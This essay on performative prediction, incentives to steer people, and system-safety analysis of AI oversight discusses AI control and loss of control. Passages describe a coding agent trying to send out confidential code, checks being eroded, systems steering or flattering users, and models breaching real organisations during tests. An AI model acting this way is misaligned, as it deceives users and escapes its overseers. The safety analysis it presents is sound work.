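Companies adapt as well. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that Waymo has been making its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a product manager at Waymo, said that cars which are too passive disrupt traffic, and that the company could not have expanded in San Francisco's busy streets without the change. One pedestrian described a Waymo accelerating as soon as he had passed its front bumper. An assumption about how people treat these cars could therefore also go out of date because the cars now drive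 differently from the ones people learned about.

Changing Lanes considers four responses to exploitation. A city could accept slower traffic, fine people whom the cars' cameras catch, give the cars separate lanes, or encourage public disapproval. The newsletter prefers disapproval and compares it with the change in attitudes to smoking in restaurants, but offers no data. Accepting slower traffic would mean designing around a new assumption about walkers. With the other three responses, the city would try to control walkers' behaviour.

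### Predictions that change their own data

An engineer might hope to keep up with such changes by retraining the software on new data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) shows when this works. The paper calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

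Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed probability distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the distribution depend on the model in use. If θ stands for the model's parameters, then D(θ) is the distribution of cases that results when people act on that model's predictions. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a case z. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the cases that it brings about:

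PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A model could then be called best in two senses. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk. A *performatively stable* model has the lowest loss of any model on the data it produced, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A stable model may still have a higher performative risk than another model, because the other model would have produced different data.

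Idealised retraining means repeatedly choosing the model with the lowest loss on the data that the previous model produced. Whether this process converges depends on three numbers.

- ε is the sensitivity of the data. It limits how far the distribution can move when the parameters move by one unit.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change.
- γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. A larger γ means that the data pin down the best model more firmly.

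Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable point. Each round multiplies the distance to that point by at most εβ/γ. If ε is too large, or if the loss lacks either of the two properties, retraining can fail to converge.

One of their examples has no stable point. In a traffic version, drivers avoid a road whenever an app gives at least a 50% chance of a jam, and otherwise crowd onto it. After a jam, the retrained app predicts another, so drivers stay away and the road is clear. The app then predicts a clear road, so drivers crowd onto it and cause a jam. More data can't help, because drivers' response to either forecast, "jam" or "clear", makes it false.

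### A fleet that predicts risky crossings

Suppose a fleet of driverless cars predicts t risky crossings a day at a junction, and drives more cautiously when t is higher. Walkers notice the caution and take advantage of it. The actual number of crossings averages

y = 10 + 0.5t.

The operator's loss is half the squared error of the prediction, plus 2 for every crossing:

loss = ½(y − t)² + 2y.

This example ignores random variation around the average. If the fleet first predicts 10 crossings, the number that took place before it was cautious, then 15 occur. Retraining treats the crossings in the latest data as fixed, so its best prediction is that same number. Predicting 15 leads to 17.5 crossings, and predicting 17.5 leads to 18.75. The process settles at 20, where the prediction exactly matches the number of crossings and the loss is 2 × 20 = 40.

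In this example β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.5, so the condition for convergence holds, and the remaining distance halves each time. If each predicted crossing led to 1.2 additional crossings instead of 0.5, the predictions would rise from 10 to 22, 36.4, 53.7 and so on until something outside the model stopped them.

To find the optimum, the operator has to take the walkers' response into account before choosing t. Putting 10 + 0.5t in place of y gives

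PR(t) = ½(10 − 0.5t)² + 2(10 + 0.5t).

This is lowest at t = 16, when 18 crossings occur. The error of 2 adds ½ × 2² = 2 and the crossings add 36, for a total of 38. The fleet gets a better score by predicting too few crossings, because the cars are then a little less cautious and two fewer people step out. The operator makes this error deliberately to steer the walkers.

How far to steer people's behavior depends on the penalty the loss function gives each crossing. If the penalty is w instead of 2, the best prediction is 20 − 2w and the number of crossings is 20 − w. With a penalty of 5, the fleet would predict 10 crossings and 15 would occur. The loss function also gives every crossing the same penalty, whatever the car's speed. If less cautious cars made each remaining crossing more dangerous, the option with the better score could injure more people.

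Steering can improve a score even when the loss measures only accuracy. In Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin, the forecast affects how the coin lands. Similarly, imagine two groups of borrowers, with default rates of 60% and 40% if no forecast is made, and a forecast that moves each group's actual rate by a fifth of the forecast's distance from 50%. Forecasts of 62.5% for the first group and 37.5% for the second match the resulting rates exactly. But forecasts of about 66.7% and 33.3% have a slightly lower squared error (0.2333 compared with 0.2344), although the actual rates are only 63.3% and 36.7%. The exaggerated forecasts push the two groups' default rates further apart, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict.

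Perdomo and colleagues also show that the stable and optimal points can't be far apart when the data respond only weakly. The distance is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how quickly the loss changes with the data. In the fleet example, if predictions and crossings both stay between 10 and 20, L is 12 and the bound is also 12. The true distance is 4, so the bound holds but is too loose to be much use. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) finds that when the data respond more strongly, stable points can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum, and in some cases retraining converges to the highest performative risk instead of the lowest.

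Accurate forecasts may therefore hide a bad outcome. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however the predictions affect them, but that such predictions are often undesirable. At the junction, an engineer who checked only the forecast error would see it fall to zero and miss that the number of risky crossings had doubled.

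### What retraining cannot see

Computing the fleet's optimum required the formula for y, and Perdomo and colleagues expect a decision-maker generally won't know such a formula. They tested retraining in a simulation that started with real credit records, but they had to model how applicants would change their records in response. An operator who wants to measure the response at a real junction has to try different levels of caution on the people who cross there.

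The operator also has to work out whether the fleet caused a change. Risky crossings might increase because a school opened nearby. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses how to detect drift caused by a model's own predictions. A city could help by leaving the cars' behaviour unchanged at a similar junction and comparing the number of risky crossings at each.

The theory also assumes that D(θ) stays the same over time, so that deploying the same model twice produces the same behaviour. People may not satisfy this assumption, because they remember what happened before. At the Israeli day-care centres, for example, lateness stayed high after the fine ended, although the rules were then the same as at the start. Similarly, walkers who have learned that driverless cars stop may keep stepping out after the operator makes the cars less cautious. If the operator lowered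 the prediction from 20 to 16 but still faced 20 crossings, the loss would be ½ × 4² + 40 = 48, which is worse than leaving the fleet unchanged.

Retraining more gently can prevent some instability. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, describes a version of retraining that adds a penalty to prevent large jumps between one model and the next. This helps when the software overreacts to new data, but not when an operator wants to undo a habit that people have already formed. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that performative prediction is such a broad setting that many problems within it have simpler, more practical solutions than its general methods. At a crossing, for instance, shortening the wait at the signal might help more than improving the forecast.

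### Delayed effects of fair lending rules

Performative prediction is about whether a model suits the data it creates, and a related question is how the model affects the people in that data. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu et al., 2018) examines this question for rules that require a lender to treat two groups equally in some statistical sense, such as approving the same share of each. It finds that common fairness rules do not in general improve a disadvantaged group's position over time, and can harm the group in cases where a lender free to maximise its profit would not. A single round of lending is enough to produce this effect.

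An illustrative calculation shows why. Suppose that repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and that defaulting lowers it by 100. A borrower with probability p of repaying can expect a change of

50p − 100(1 − p) = 150p − 100

points, which is positive only if p is more than two-thirds. Suppose also that the bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it lends only to people whose chance of repaying is more than 80%. People between two-thirds and 80% would benefit from a loan but don't get one. A fairness rule that leads the bank to lend to someone with a 75% chance raises her expected score by 12.5 points. If the rule goes further and brings in someone with a 60% chance, her expected score falls by 10 points. Her next application will then be harder, although the approval rates looked fair on the day.

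The result is evidence against judging a fairness rule by approval rates alone, but not against fairness rules in general, since a moderate rule helps in this example. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) makes the later effect part of the design problem. A designer defines a number that is zero or negative when a model's delayed impact is acceptable, and the method looks for the most accurate model that keeps the number at or below zero. Dean and colleagues described fair machine learning as mostly static, so this work is an exception. Someone still has to decide which later effects to measure and how long to wait before measuring them.

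### Removing the reason to steer

A system trained on rewards can learn to steer people even if nobody intended it to. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, give the example of a recommender that earns more clicks by making its users' tastes more predictable. Rewarding the system for encouraging the right tastes would require a designer to specify which tastes are right. Farquhar and colleagues would rather give the system no incentive to change tastes.

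"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" calls a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and deliberate action on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. Pedestrians' expectations about cars might be another, since a self-driving car that learns from experience could discover that occasionally stopping late frightens people into staying on the kerb.

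Farquhar and colleagues find such incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. In a diagram with a single decision, the system can have an incentive to control some part of the world only if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that part, to its reward. The frightening car has such a chain, because braking late scares walkers and their fear makes its journey faster.

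A *path-specific objective* removes this chain from the calculation. The designer first chooses a default action and estimates what state the delicate part of the world would be in if the system took that action. The system then scores every possible action as if the delicate part were in that state. An action's score still includes the good it does by other routes, but steering people doesn't raise the score.

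Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot fetching an ice cream. The ice cream melts on the long path, so the robot earns a reward of only 1. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it beside a river. An ordinary reward-maximising robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. With a path-specific objective, the robot scores the short path as if the person were still standing there. Pushing then gains it nothing, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short path, because the objective lets it respond to changes it had no reason to cause.

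The default is an assumption about how people behave, and it can be wrong. Suppose the fleet's designer treats walkers' behaviour as delicate and sets the default to 10 crossings, the number before the cars arrived. The fleet would keep predicting 10 even when 15 people cross. Using the latest count as the default and updating it regularly would be better, and this is the same procedure as retraining. The fleet would then have no incentive to understate the risk, and it would settle at 20 crossings instead of the optimum of 18.

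Estimating what would have happened can also be difficult. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments alone can't determine the quantities the method needs beyond the effects of a single step. Designers have to add assumptions or use a simulation. If they simulate the walkers, they again need a model of how people behave.

### The effect can remain without the incentive

The main limit of this approach is that a system can change people's behavior even when it has no incentive to. The fleet with the updated default gains nothing from extra crossings but still doubles them, because pedestrians respond to cautious driving regardless of why the cars drive that way.

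Farquhar and colleagues found the same thing in a simulated recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article, where users became more interested in whatever they saw. By default, training gradually favoured predictable users and made their tastes even more predictable. Path-specific objectives slowed this drift without much loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. An accurate recommender shows people more of what they already like, which strengthens those tastes. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

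The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part of the world can withstand side effects. Farquhar and colleagues call this property "stability", in a different sense from the stable points of retraining. They suggest that political beliefs might be stable to some degree, since people already meet influences from many directions. They also say that stability is hard to prove, though a single example can disprove it. A designer would need evidence that pedestrians keep their distance from cars that are cautious for good reasons, and that evidence is mixed.

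A designer could instead try to limit how the system changes people. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes estimating before deployment how a recommender would change its users' preferences, and penalising changes that depart from a set of "safe shifts". The method uses data instead of a programmer's guess to model how preferences change. But nobody can observe preferences directly, so it also needs a model of how people's choices reveal them. Someone also has to decide which shifts are safe.

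### Whose preferences should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines why that last choice is so hard. Alignment methods usually represent human wishes with one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, which changes over time and which the system can influence. The same action may then be good by the person's earlier standards and bad by her later ones.

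In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. He hates the first exposure and rates it −100, but it makes him a believer, and he rates each later exposure +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead, since over three steps the ratings total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks implicitly have this objective.

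Using only Bob's initial ratings protects him if he starts out as a sceptic. But if he starts as a believer, the system keeps him one, and would even convert him back if he changed his mind. Relying on his final ratings is worse, because the system can make any course of action look good by changing Bob before he judges it. Carroll and colleagues liken this to a common way of training language models, in which people compare finished answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A model could win their preference by flattering them or withholding information, as well as by giving a good answer.

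No single planning horizon removes every incentive to influence people. A shorter one helps in some cases. For example, a system that plans only two steps ahead gains nothing by converting Bob. But a short-sighted recommender would choose clickbait, because it attracts clicks today and users lose trust in the site only later. A recommender that planned further ahead would take that loss into account.

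Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find flaws in each. They group Farquhar and colleagues' approach with objectives that judge a system by the preferences people would have had without it. Such objectives avoid locking people into their initial views, but they give up on helping people improve on the views they would have reached anyway. They can also still reward harmful influence. In another example, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. A system that serves his natural preferences would push him into poetry, and he would come to regret it.

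The most cautious of the eight objectives are safer but may leave a system with little to do. One permits only behaviour that lets people's preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system. Another, proposed by Carroll and colleagues, permits influence only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as no action. In Bob's case only inaction qualifies, because the sceptic and the believer disagree about every other option. Carroll and colleagues still expect acceptable compromises to be possible, since people manage to help one another without a theory of whose preferences count. They also note that the same numbers can represent influence that seems welcome or sinister, depending on the story attached to them, so the legitimacy of influence can't be determined from the mathematics alone.

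A ban on influence would lead to an especially high loss at the junction. The number of crossings is 10 + 0.5t, so it stays at 10 only if t is zero. A fleet that had to leave walkers' behaviour unchanged would therefore have to drive as if nobody ever stepped out, even though ten people a day did. Its loss would be ½ × 10² + 2 × 10 = 70, compared with 40 for the fleet that simply retrains.

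## Organisations and regulators as safety controls

A fleet operator that relies on a habit among pedestrians needs someone who will notice when the habit changes and has the authority to slow the cars or take them off the road. A proof about the car can't provide that monitoring or authority. System safety, a branch of engineering that developed around missiles, aircraft and other hazardous technology, makes these duties part of the design. *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, sets out its best-known modern form.

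### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson explains accidents in terms of *safety constraints*, which are limits on behaviour that a human or technical part of the system must enforce. An accident happens because the designers left out a necessary constraint or because nobody enforced it, so it can happen even when every part worked as its makers intended.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) gives the example of a Tesla that crashed near Williston, Florida, in May 2016 while its driver was using Autopilot. A truck crossed the highway in front of the car, neither the driver nor Autopilot braked, and the driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Tesla had not designed the automation to recognise a truck crossing its path. The Board also found that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods and use Autopilot in ways Tesla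 had warned against.

Dobbe looks for missing constraints. Autopilot could have switched off safely when the driver stopped paying attention, or Tesla could have restricted it to roads where its poor recognition of crossing traffic would do no harm. An investigator looking for a broken part would find none in the car and might blame the driver.

### From the legislature to the road

Leveson models a system as a hierarchy of controllers. For a fleet of driverless cars, the legislature is at the top and passes a law requiring the cars to have a permit. A regulator sets the permit's conditions, such as reporting every collision. The company's management turns these conditions into policy and sets the safety budget. Its operations team sets the cars' speed at each crossing and decides when to withdraw them from service. At the bottom, remote operators and the driving software control the cars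 themselves.

Information travels up the hierarchy. The cars record near misses, the operations team summarises them for management, the company reports to the regulator, and the regulator answers to the legislature. Courts, insurers, unions and the press add facts that the company might not volunteer. Leveson draws a parallel hierarchy for product development, because designers need to tell operators what they assumed and hear from them when an assumption stops being true.

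Even where these upward channels formally exist, incentives can discourage people from using them. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, collected the views of specialists from five aviation and space bodies, including the US Federal Aviation Administration and NASA. The specialists said manufacturers were strongly reluctant to bring more effective safety analysis methods to regulators, because any new concern could lengthen certification.

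Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, had already drawn a similar hierarchy from government down to hazardous work in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He used it to explain why organisations become less safe over time. As managers try to save money and staff try to save effort, everyday practice drifts towards the limit of what is safe unless something counteracts it. Rasmussen concluded that this drift is predictable and therefore manageable. Leveson builds on this, arguing that good design can prevent the drift or that an organisation can watch for early signs of it.

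*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) describes how such drift could develop around an AI agent that writes code inside the company that built it. Staff grant exceptions to the agent's permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same review requirements as the number of changes grows. Each decision is reasonable, but together they weaken every check.

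If four independent checks each miss one dangerous change in ten, 1 in 10,000 gets past all four. If the checks weaken until each misses three in ten, 81 in 10,000 get through, and more if the checks tend to miss the same changes. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents about AI developers, so they predict this weakening but have not observed it.

### What "control" means

In system safety, controlling a process means keeping it within limits by monitoring it and responding, which does not require specifying everything that people do. Dobbe counts physical design, company rules, regulation and a culture of reporting problems as forms of control. He writes that any controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it behaves.

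Dobbe applies these conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, based partly on a risk classification system. The system relied on illegitimate inputs, and nobody had modelled what a false accusation would do to a family. He argues that if officials had modelled those effects, they would have seen the need for a constraint against unjustified accusations, including a proper way to dispute them.

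At the pedestrian crossing, a city might adopt the constraint that cars must approach slowly enough to stop for anyone who steps out. Each quarter it measures the shortest gap people leave between themselves and an approaching car, and resets the speed limit to match. With the braking figures used earlier, a gap of 20 metres allows a speed of about 11.9 metres per second, and a shorter gap requires a lower speed. The city adjusts the speed of cars to where people step out, without specifying where they should do so.

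This feedback works badly if the city has the wrong model of how people respond. For example, people might learn to step out when a car is at 80% of its stopping distance. Cars travelling at 10 metres per second need 15 metres to stop, so people soon leave only 12. The city lowers the limit to 8.7 metres per second so that cars can stop in 12 metres, but people then leave only 9.6. Two more rounds lower the limit to 7.6 and then 6.6 metres per second (24 km/h). The cars also break the constraint in every quarter, because the city lowers the limit only after the gap has shrunk. With a better model, it could leave a larger margin or shorten the wait at the signal.

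System safety therefore falls between the two approaches that Dean and colleagues contrasted, designing everyone's incentives and building around fixed customs. In Leveson's approach, the designer limits certain behaviour, expects the rest to keep changing, and assigns someone to respond. Staff who redesign their own work provide useful information as well as causing drift. But the designer can only assign a constraint to someone with the power to enforce it, and the method doesn't confer that power.

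### The four steps of STPA on a coding agent

Leveson's method for finding missing constraints is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Carlucci and colleagues apply it to a coding agent at an imaginary AI company, with safeguards based on what real developers have published.

The analysts begin with *losses*, the outcomes they want to prevent. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) defines a loss as the violation of something a stakeholder values, so the choice of stakeholders affects the rest of the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues take the company's point of view and list six losses, including the loss of human control over its code and infrastructure. They then list eight *hazards*, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. One is that the safeguards don't match what the agent can do. Inverting this hazard gives the safety constraint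 that the safeguards must always match or exceed the agent's capabilities. Under a further constraint, if the safeguards fall short, the company must detect the mismatch and then either strengthen them or restrict the agent.

In the second step, the analysts map who controls what. A safety and security team oversees the software engineers and the agent, the engineers direct the agent, and the agent changes the company's code. The analysts draw commands going down and information coming back up, as on Leveson's ladder.

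They next ask how each command could lead to a hazard. Someone might fail to give it, give it when doing so causes harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or apply it for too long or too short a time. Carlucci and colleagues highlight the case in which the safety team gives the stop command only after the agent has produced something dangerous. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) identifies errors of timing and duration as especially hard to overcome, because an AI system can act much faster than the people controlling it.

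Finally, the analysts work out why the command might come late. The warning could sit in a queue, or the team could see it at once but have to wait for slow approval. Mylius (2025) adds a more political explanation for a similar agent in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. In his scenario, the responsible team notices an attempt to send out confidential code but delays the shutdown so that an important research project can finish. Security staff lack the authority to overrule the research managers, and everyone persuades themselves that closer monitoring will be enough.

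Suppose that the agent makes a change every 20 seconds, a warning takes 30 minutes to reach the team, and the team takes another 15 minutes to decide. The agent can make 135 further changes before it stops. Even a monitor that recognised every dangerous change would not reduce this number if its warnings still took 30 minutes to arrive. The company could instead keep each change in an isolated copy of the code until the monitor has reported, and let whoever is on duty stop the agent without asking a manager. This would slow the work and cause some unnecessary stops.

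### Whether STPA finds what other methods miss

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with two older methods. Fault tree analysis (FTA) works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) examines how each component might fail. Twenty-one students, in three groups of seven, used all three methods, applying each to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system.

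| Method | Share of all safety requirements found | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| FTA | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA took longest but found about 10% more requirements per minute than FMEA. Each method's score comes from only three group reports, and the students had little experience of safety analysis. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner calculated each method's share from the requirements that at least one of the three methods had found, so the shares do not account for requirements that all three missed. They also classified the requirements partly with a scheme from Leveson's book, which could favour her method, STPA. They counted software safety requirements, not hazards or accidents prevented.

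The aviation specialists applied STPA to real systems that other teams had already examined with standard methods. They then compared their results with flaws that had emerged in service and that neither group had known about during its analysis. Thomas and Van Houdt report that the specialists found real flaws the earlier teams had missed. Most of the specialists also believed that STPA would catch the automation and human-factors problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice does. This test is closer to real work than the student experiment, but its conclusions rest on the participants' own judgements, and Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook.

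Mylius also cites a Google pilot in which two engineers applied STPA part-time for five months. In its own account of the pilot, Google estimated that the analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if it had been done at the outset.

The evidence for AI is weaker still. Mylius compared his results with a published sketch of a safety argument, which its writers never meant to be complete, and he accepts that another systematic method might have found the same problems. Carlucci and colleagues warn that different analysts would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards. They didn't rank the hazards by likelihood because the companies don't publish the operating data needed to do so. These studies give a developer good reason to try STPA alongside its existing tests, but they can't show how many accidents it would prevent.

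### Why a safe model is not enough

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) uses the same theory to criticise the *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts wrote for governments. The report's glossary defines a system as one or more AI models combined with parts such as an interface or content filters. This definition leaves out users and operators, so a reader who adopts it may also overlook remedies such as training them, setting working procedures or banning certain uses.

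Dobbe also accuses the experts of confusing safety with reliability. An accurate facial recognition system may be dangerous if its users want to persecute a minority. A weather model that is sometimes wrong can be safe for aviation, because crews get fresh measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, because nobody can establish that a product is safe without knowing where and how people will use it.

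This is a sound objection to any certificate that covers every possible use, but it doesn't make work on the model less important. If a model lacks an ability that some harm requires, its developer has reduced the danger in many settings at once, including ones nobody has analysed. Dobbe acknowledges that the experts themselves recommend system safety approaches, although not in their executive summary.

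Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, draw lessons for AI from earlier disasters. They argue that organisations often know about a danger and fail to act on it. At Silicon Valley Bank, for instance, an internal test showed that rising interest rates would threaten the bank's bonds. The risk department responded by changing its model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and a run on its deposits destroyed it.

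In Leveson's terms, the bank had the information it needed but altered its model to suit its plans. Adding another feedback channel would not have solved this. Kroll and colleagues therefore emphasise safety culture, but warn engineers not to treat it as an operating system that an organisation can install. Culture affects which warnings people take seriously, and it is shaped by who has held power and what happened to those who spoke up. A manager can set up a reporting system in a week, but cannot specify that staff will trust it. System safety can therefore recommend a culture, but cannot design one as it would a control loop.

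### The human overseer as a component

Designers often deal with a risk by giving a person the job of approving or stopping what an AI system does. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some of those used in hiring, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

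These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

A company can build a stop button to specification, but van Lamsweerde would call it an expectation that the overseer will recognise when to press it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. Requiring oversight can then make a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shift the blame to the overseer. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that people can oversee it, and submit the justification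 and evidence to public review.

Experiments bear out much of this concern. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists assess breast scans with suggestions that seemed to come from an AI system. The least experienced gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%. If those last rates held for a system that was right 95% of the time, the expert's final answer would be right only

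0.95 × 0.82 + 0.05 × 0.45 = 80% of the time,

because the expert would overrule many correct suggestions and accept many wrong ones.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. People added most where they outperformed the AI on their own. These results can't give an error rate for overseeing agents, because an overseer may have to follow a long series of actions, unlike someone classifying images. But they do show that adding a person doesn't always make the result more accurate.

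The design of the task can also make an overseer less effective. At the imaginary company studied by Carlucci and colleagues, the reviewer reads the agent's explanation together with its code and tends to check whether the code fits the explanation, as even a careful reviewer may. The volume of work also matters, because a reviewer with six hours a day can spend six minutes on each of 60 changes but only a minute and a half on each of 240.

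Kroll and colleagues use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a larger system fails, as the safety driver did after Uber's fatal crash in Tempe. Leveson would instead change the operator's surroundings. Dobbe lists her principles: operators should have more than one way to reach a safe state, be able to act in small steps with time to see the effect, and be able to see mistakes while someone can still reverse them. For the agent that buys office supplies, the company could hold each payment for a day, release large orders in stages and let the finance department cancel an order if the approver misses a problem. Fewer of the approver's mistakes would then cost the company money.

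### Safety cases that depend on a company's conduct

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Mylius shows how to build one from STPA. To support the main claim that the system is safe to deploy, the developer argues that each hazard is under control, lists the ways each control could fail, and gives evidence of a remedy for each failure. Some of that evidence concerns software, but much of it concerns what the company's staff will do.

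Suppose a safety case relies on stopping an agent in time. The monitor raises the alarm in 95% of dangerous episodes, someone sees the alarm soon enough in 90% of those, and that person is willing and able to stop the agent in 80% of the remainder. The control then works in 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 68% of episodes. Improving the monitor to 99% raises this to 71%. If the company instead gives the person on duty clear authority, and the 80% rises to 95%, the total becomes 81%. Engineers can measure the monitor on thousands of test cases, while the company may have to estimate how often the person would stop the agent from a few drills, which don't reproduce the pressure of a product launch.

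A promise by the company's leaders is even harder to test. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. A new version removed the pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Any safety case that had relied on the pledge would have lost a premise, even though the models had not changed.

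A developer in this position may be right to argue that pausing alone would only let less careful rivals overtake it, but the argument also confirms that competition can override a company's own constraint, as in Mylius's scenario of the delayed shutdown. Anthropic had written the pledge and could withdraw it. A safety case should therefore list a voluntary commitment as an assumption about future conduct, and include what the developer will do if the assumption fails.

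Some internal commitments last longer, such as the "error budget" that Kroll and colleagues describe at large internet companies. If a service promises to be available 99.9% of the time, it may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up that time, the team delays new features. Leaders can usually overrule the delay, but they have agreed beforehand to make this difficult and to hold a review afterwards. The arrangement works because it serves the company's own interest, since customers leave an unreliable service. Kroll and colleagues conclude that where safety conflicts with that interest in both the short and the long term, the obligation has to come from outside the company.

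Outsiders may struggle to tell who has the authority to stop an AI system. Carlucci and colleagues combined published safety policies, reports and regulations into a description of a typical developer. They found someone with the authority to widen a system's deployment, but nobody named as having the authority to narrow it, or to pause or restrict the system. Such people may well exist inside the companies, but a regulator could not use the published record to verify a safety case that depended on them.

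A test meant to improve safety can fail if nobody enforces its constraints. Anadolu Agency (July 2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that misconfigured evaluations had let Anthropic's models reach the systems of three real organisations. The safety of such a test depends on keeping the model away from outside systems, so somebody has to set up that separation and somebody else should check it.

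System safety accounts well for this part of the event. But the models' behaviour mattered too, since a model that recognised the targets as real and stopped would have limited the damage. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, because they think such questions distract from organisations. The July event suggests that an analysis needs to cover both organisations and the model, and to treat the model as a controller whose choices can be unsafe.

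OpenAI proposed safety cases for training in September 2026. There is good reason to start that early, because a model can already do harm inside the company if staff give it tools or access to code. The premises of such a case would concern the developer itself, including who can change the training environment, how quickly a warning reaches them and whether they may stop an expensive run. A regulator or outside auditor would need continuing evidence on these points. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking how long staff take to respond to alerts, how many exceptions to the rules have built up and how much work each reviewer has. They would publish only summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence, since details of the monitoring could help an attacker.

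### Who controls the highest controller

Every hierarchy of controllers has a top level. A regulator can constrain a company and a legislature can constrain the regulator, but no controller in this hierarchy is above the legislature. In practice, a company's chief executive may be the highest effective controller if the law barely covers the activity or the regulator depends on the company for information.

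Voters, courts and the press can supply some of the missing control, and Leveson's ladder includes hearings and legal cases among its channels. These work slowly and with less precise goals than an engineer would want. A court generally acts after the harm, and an election decides hundreds of issues at once. Countries also have no common legislature, so a developer may face strict limits in one place and few in another. Dobbe accepts that system safety methods always establish or reinforce power relationships, and he wants vulnerable people to have a seat at the table when others design the controls. His proposal improves the information at the top, but someone must still decide who gets a seat. (Channels through which staff and the public can object are a separate subject.)

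The sociologist Charles Perrow raised a more general doubt in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and are so tightly coupled that a disturbance spreads before anyone can stop it. Complex interactions require people on the spot who can improvise, but tight coupling requires strict central procedures, and an organisation can't fully provide both. Extra safety devices may make things worse by adding interactions.

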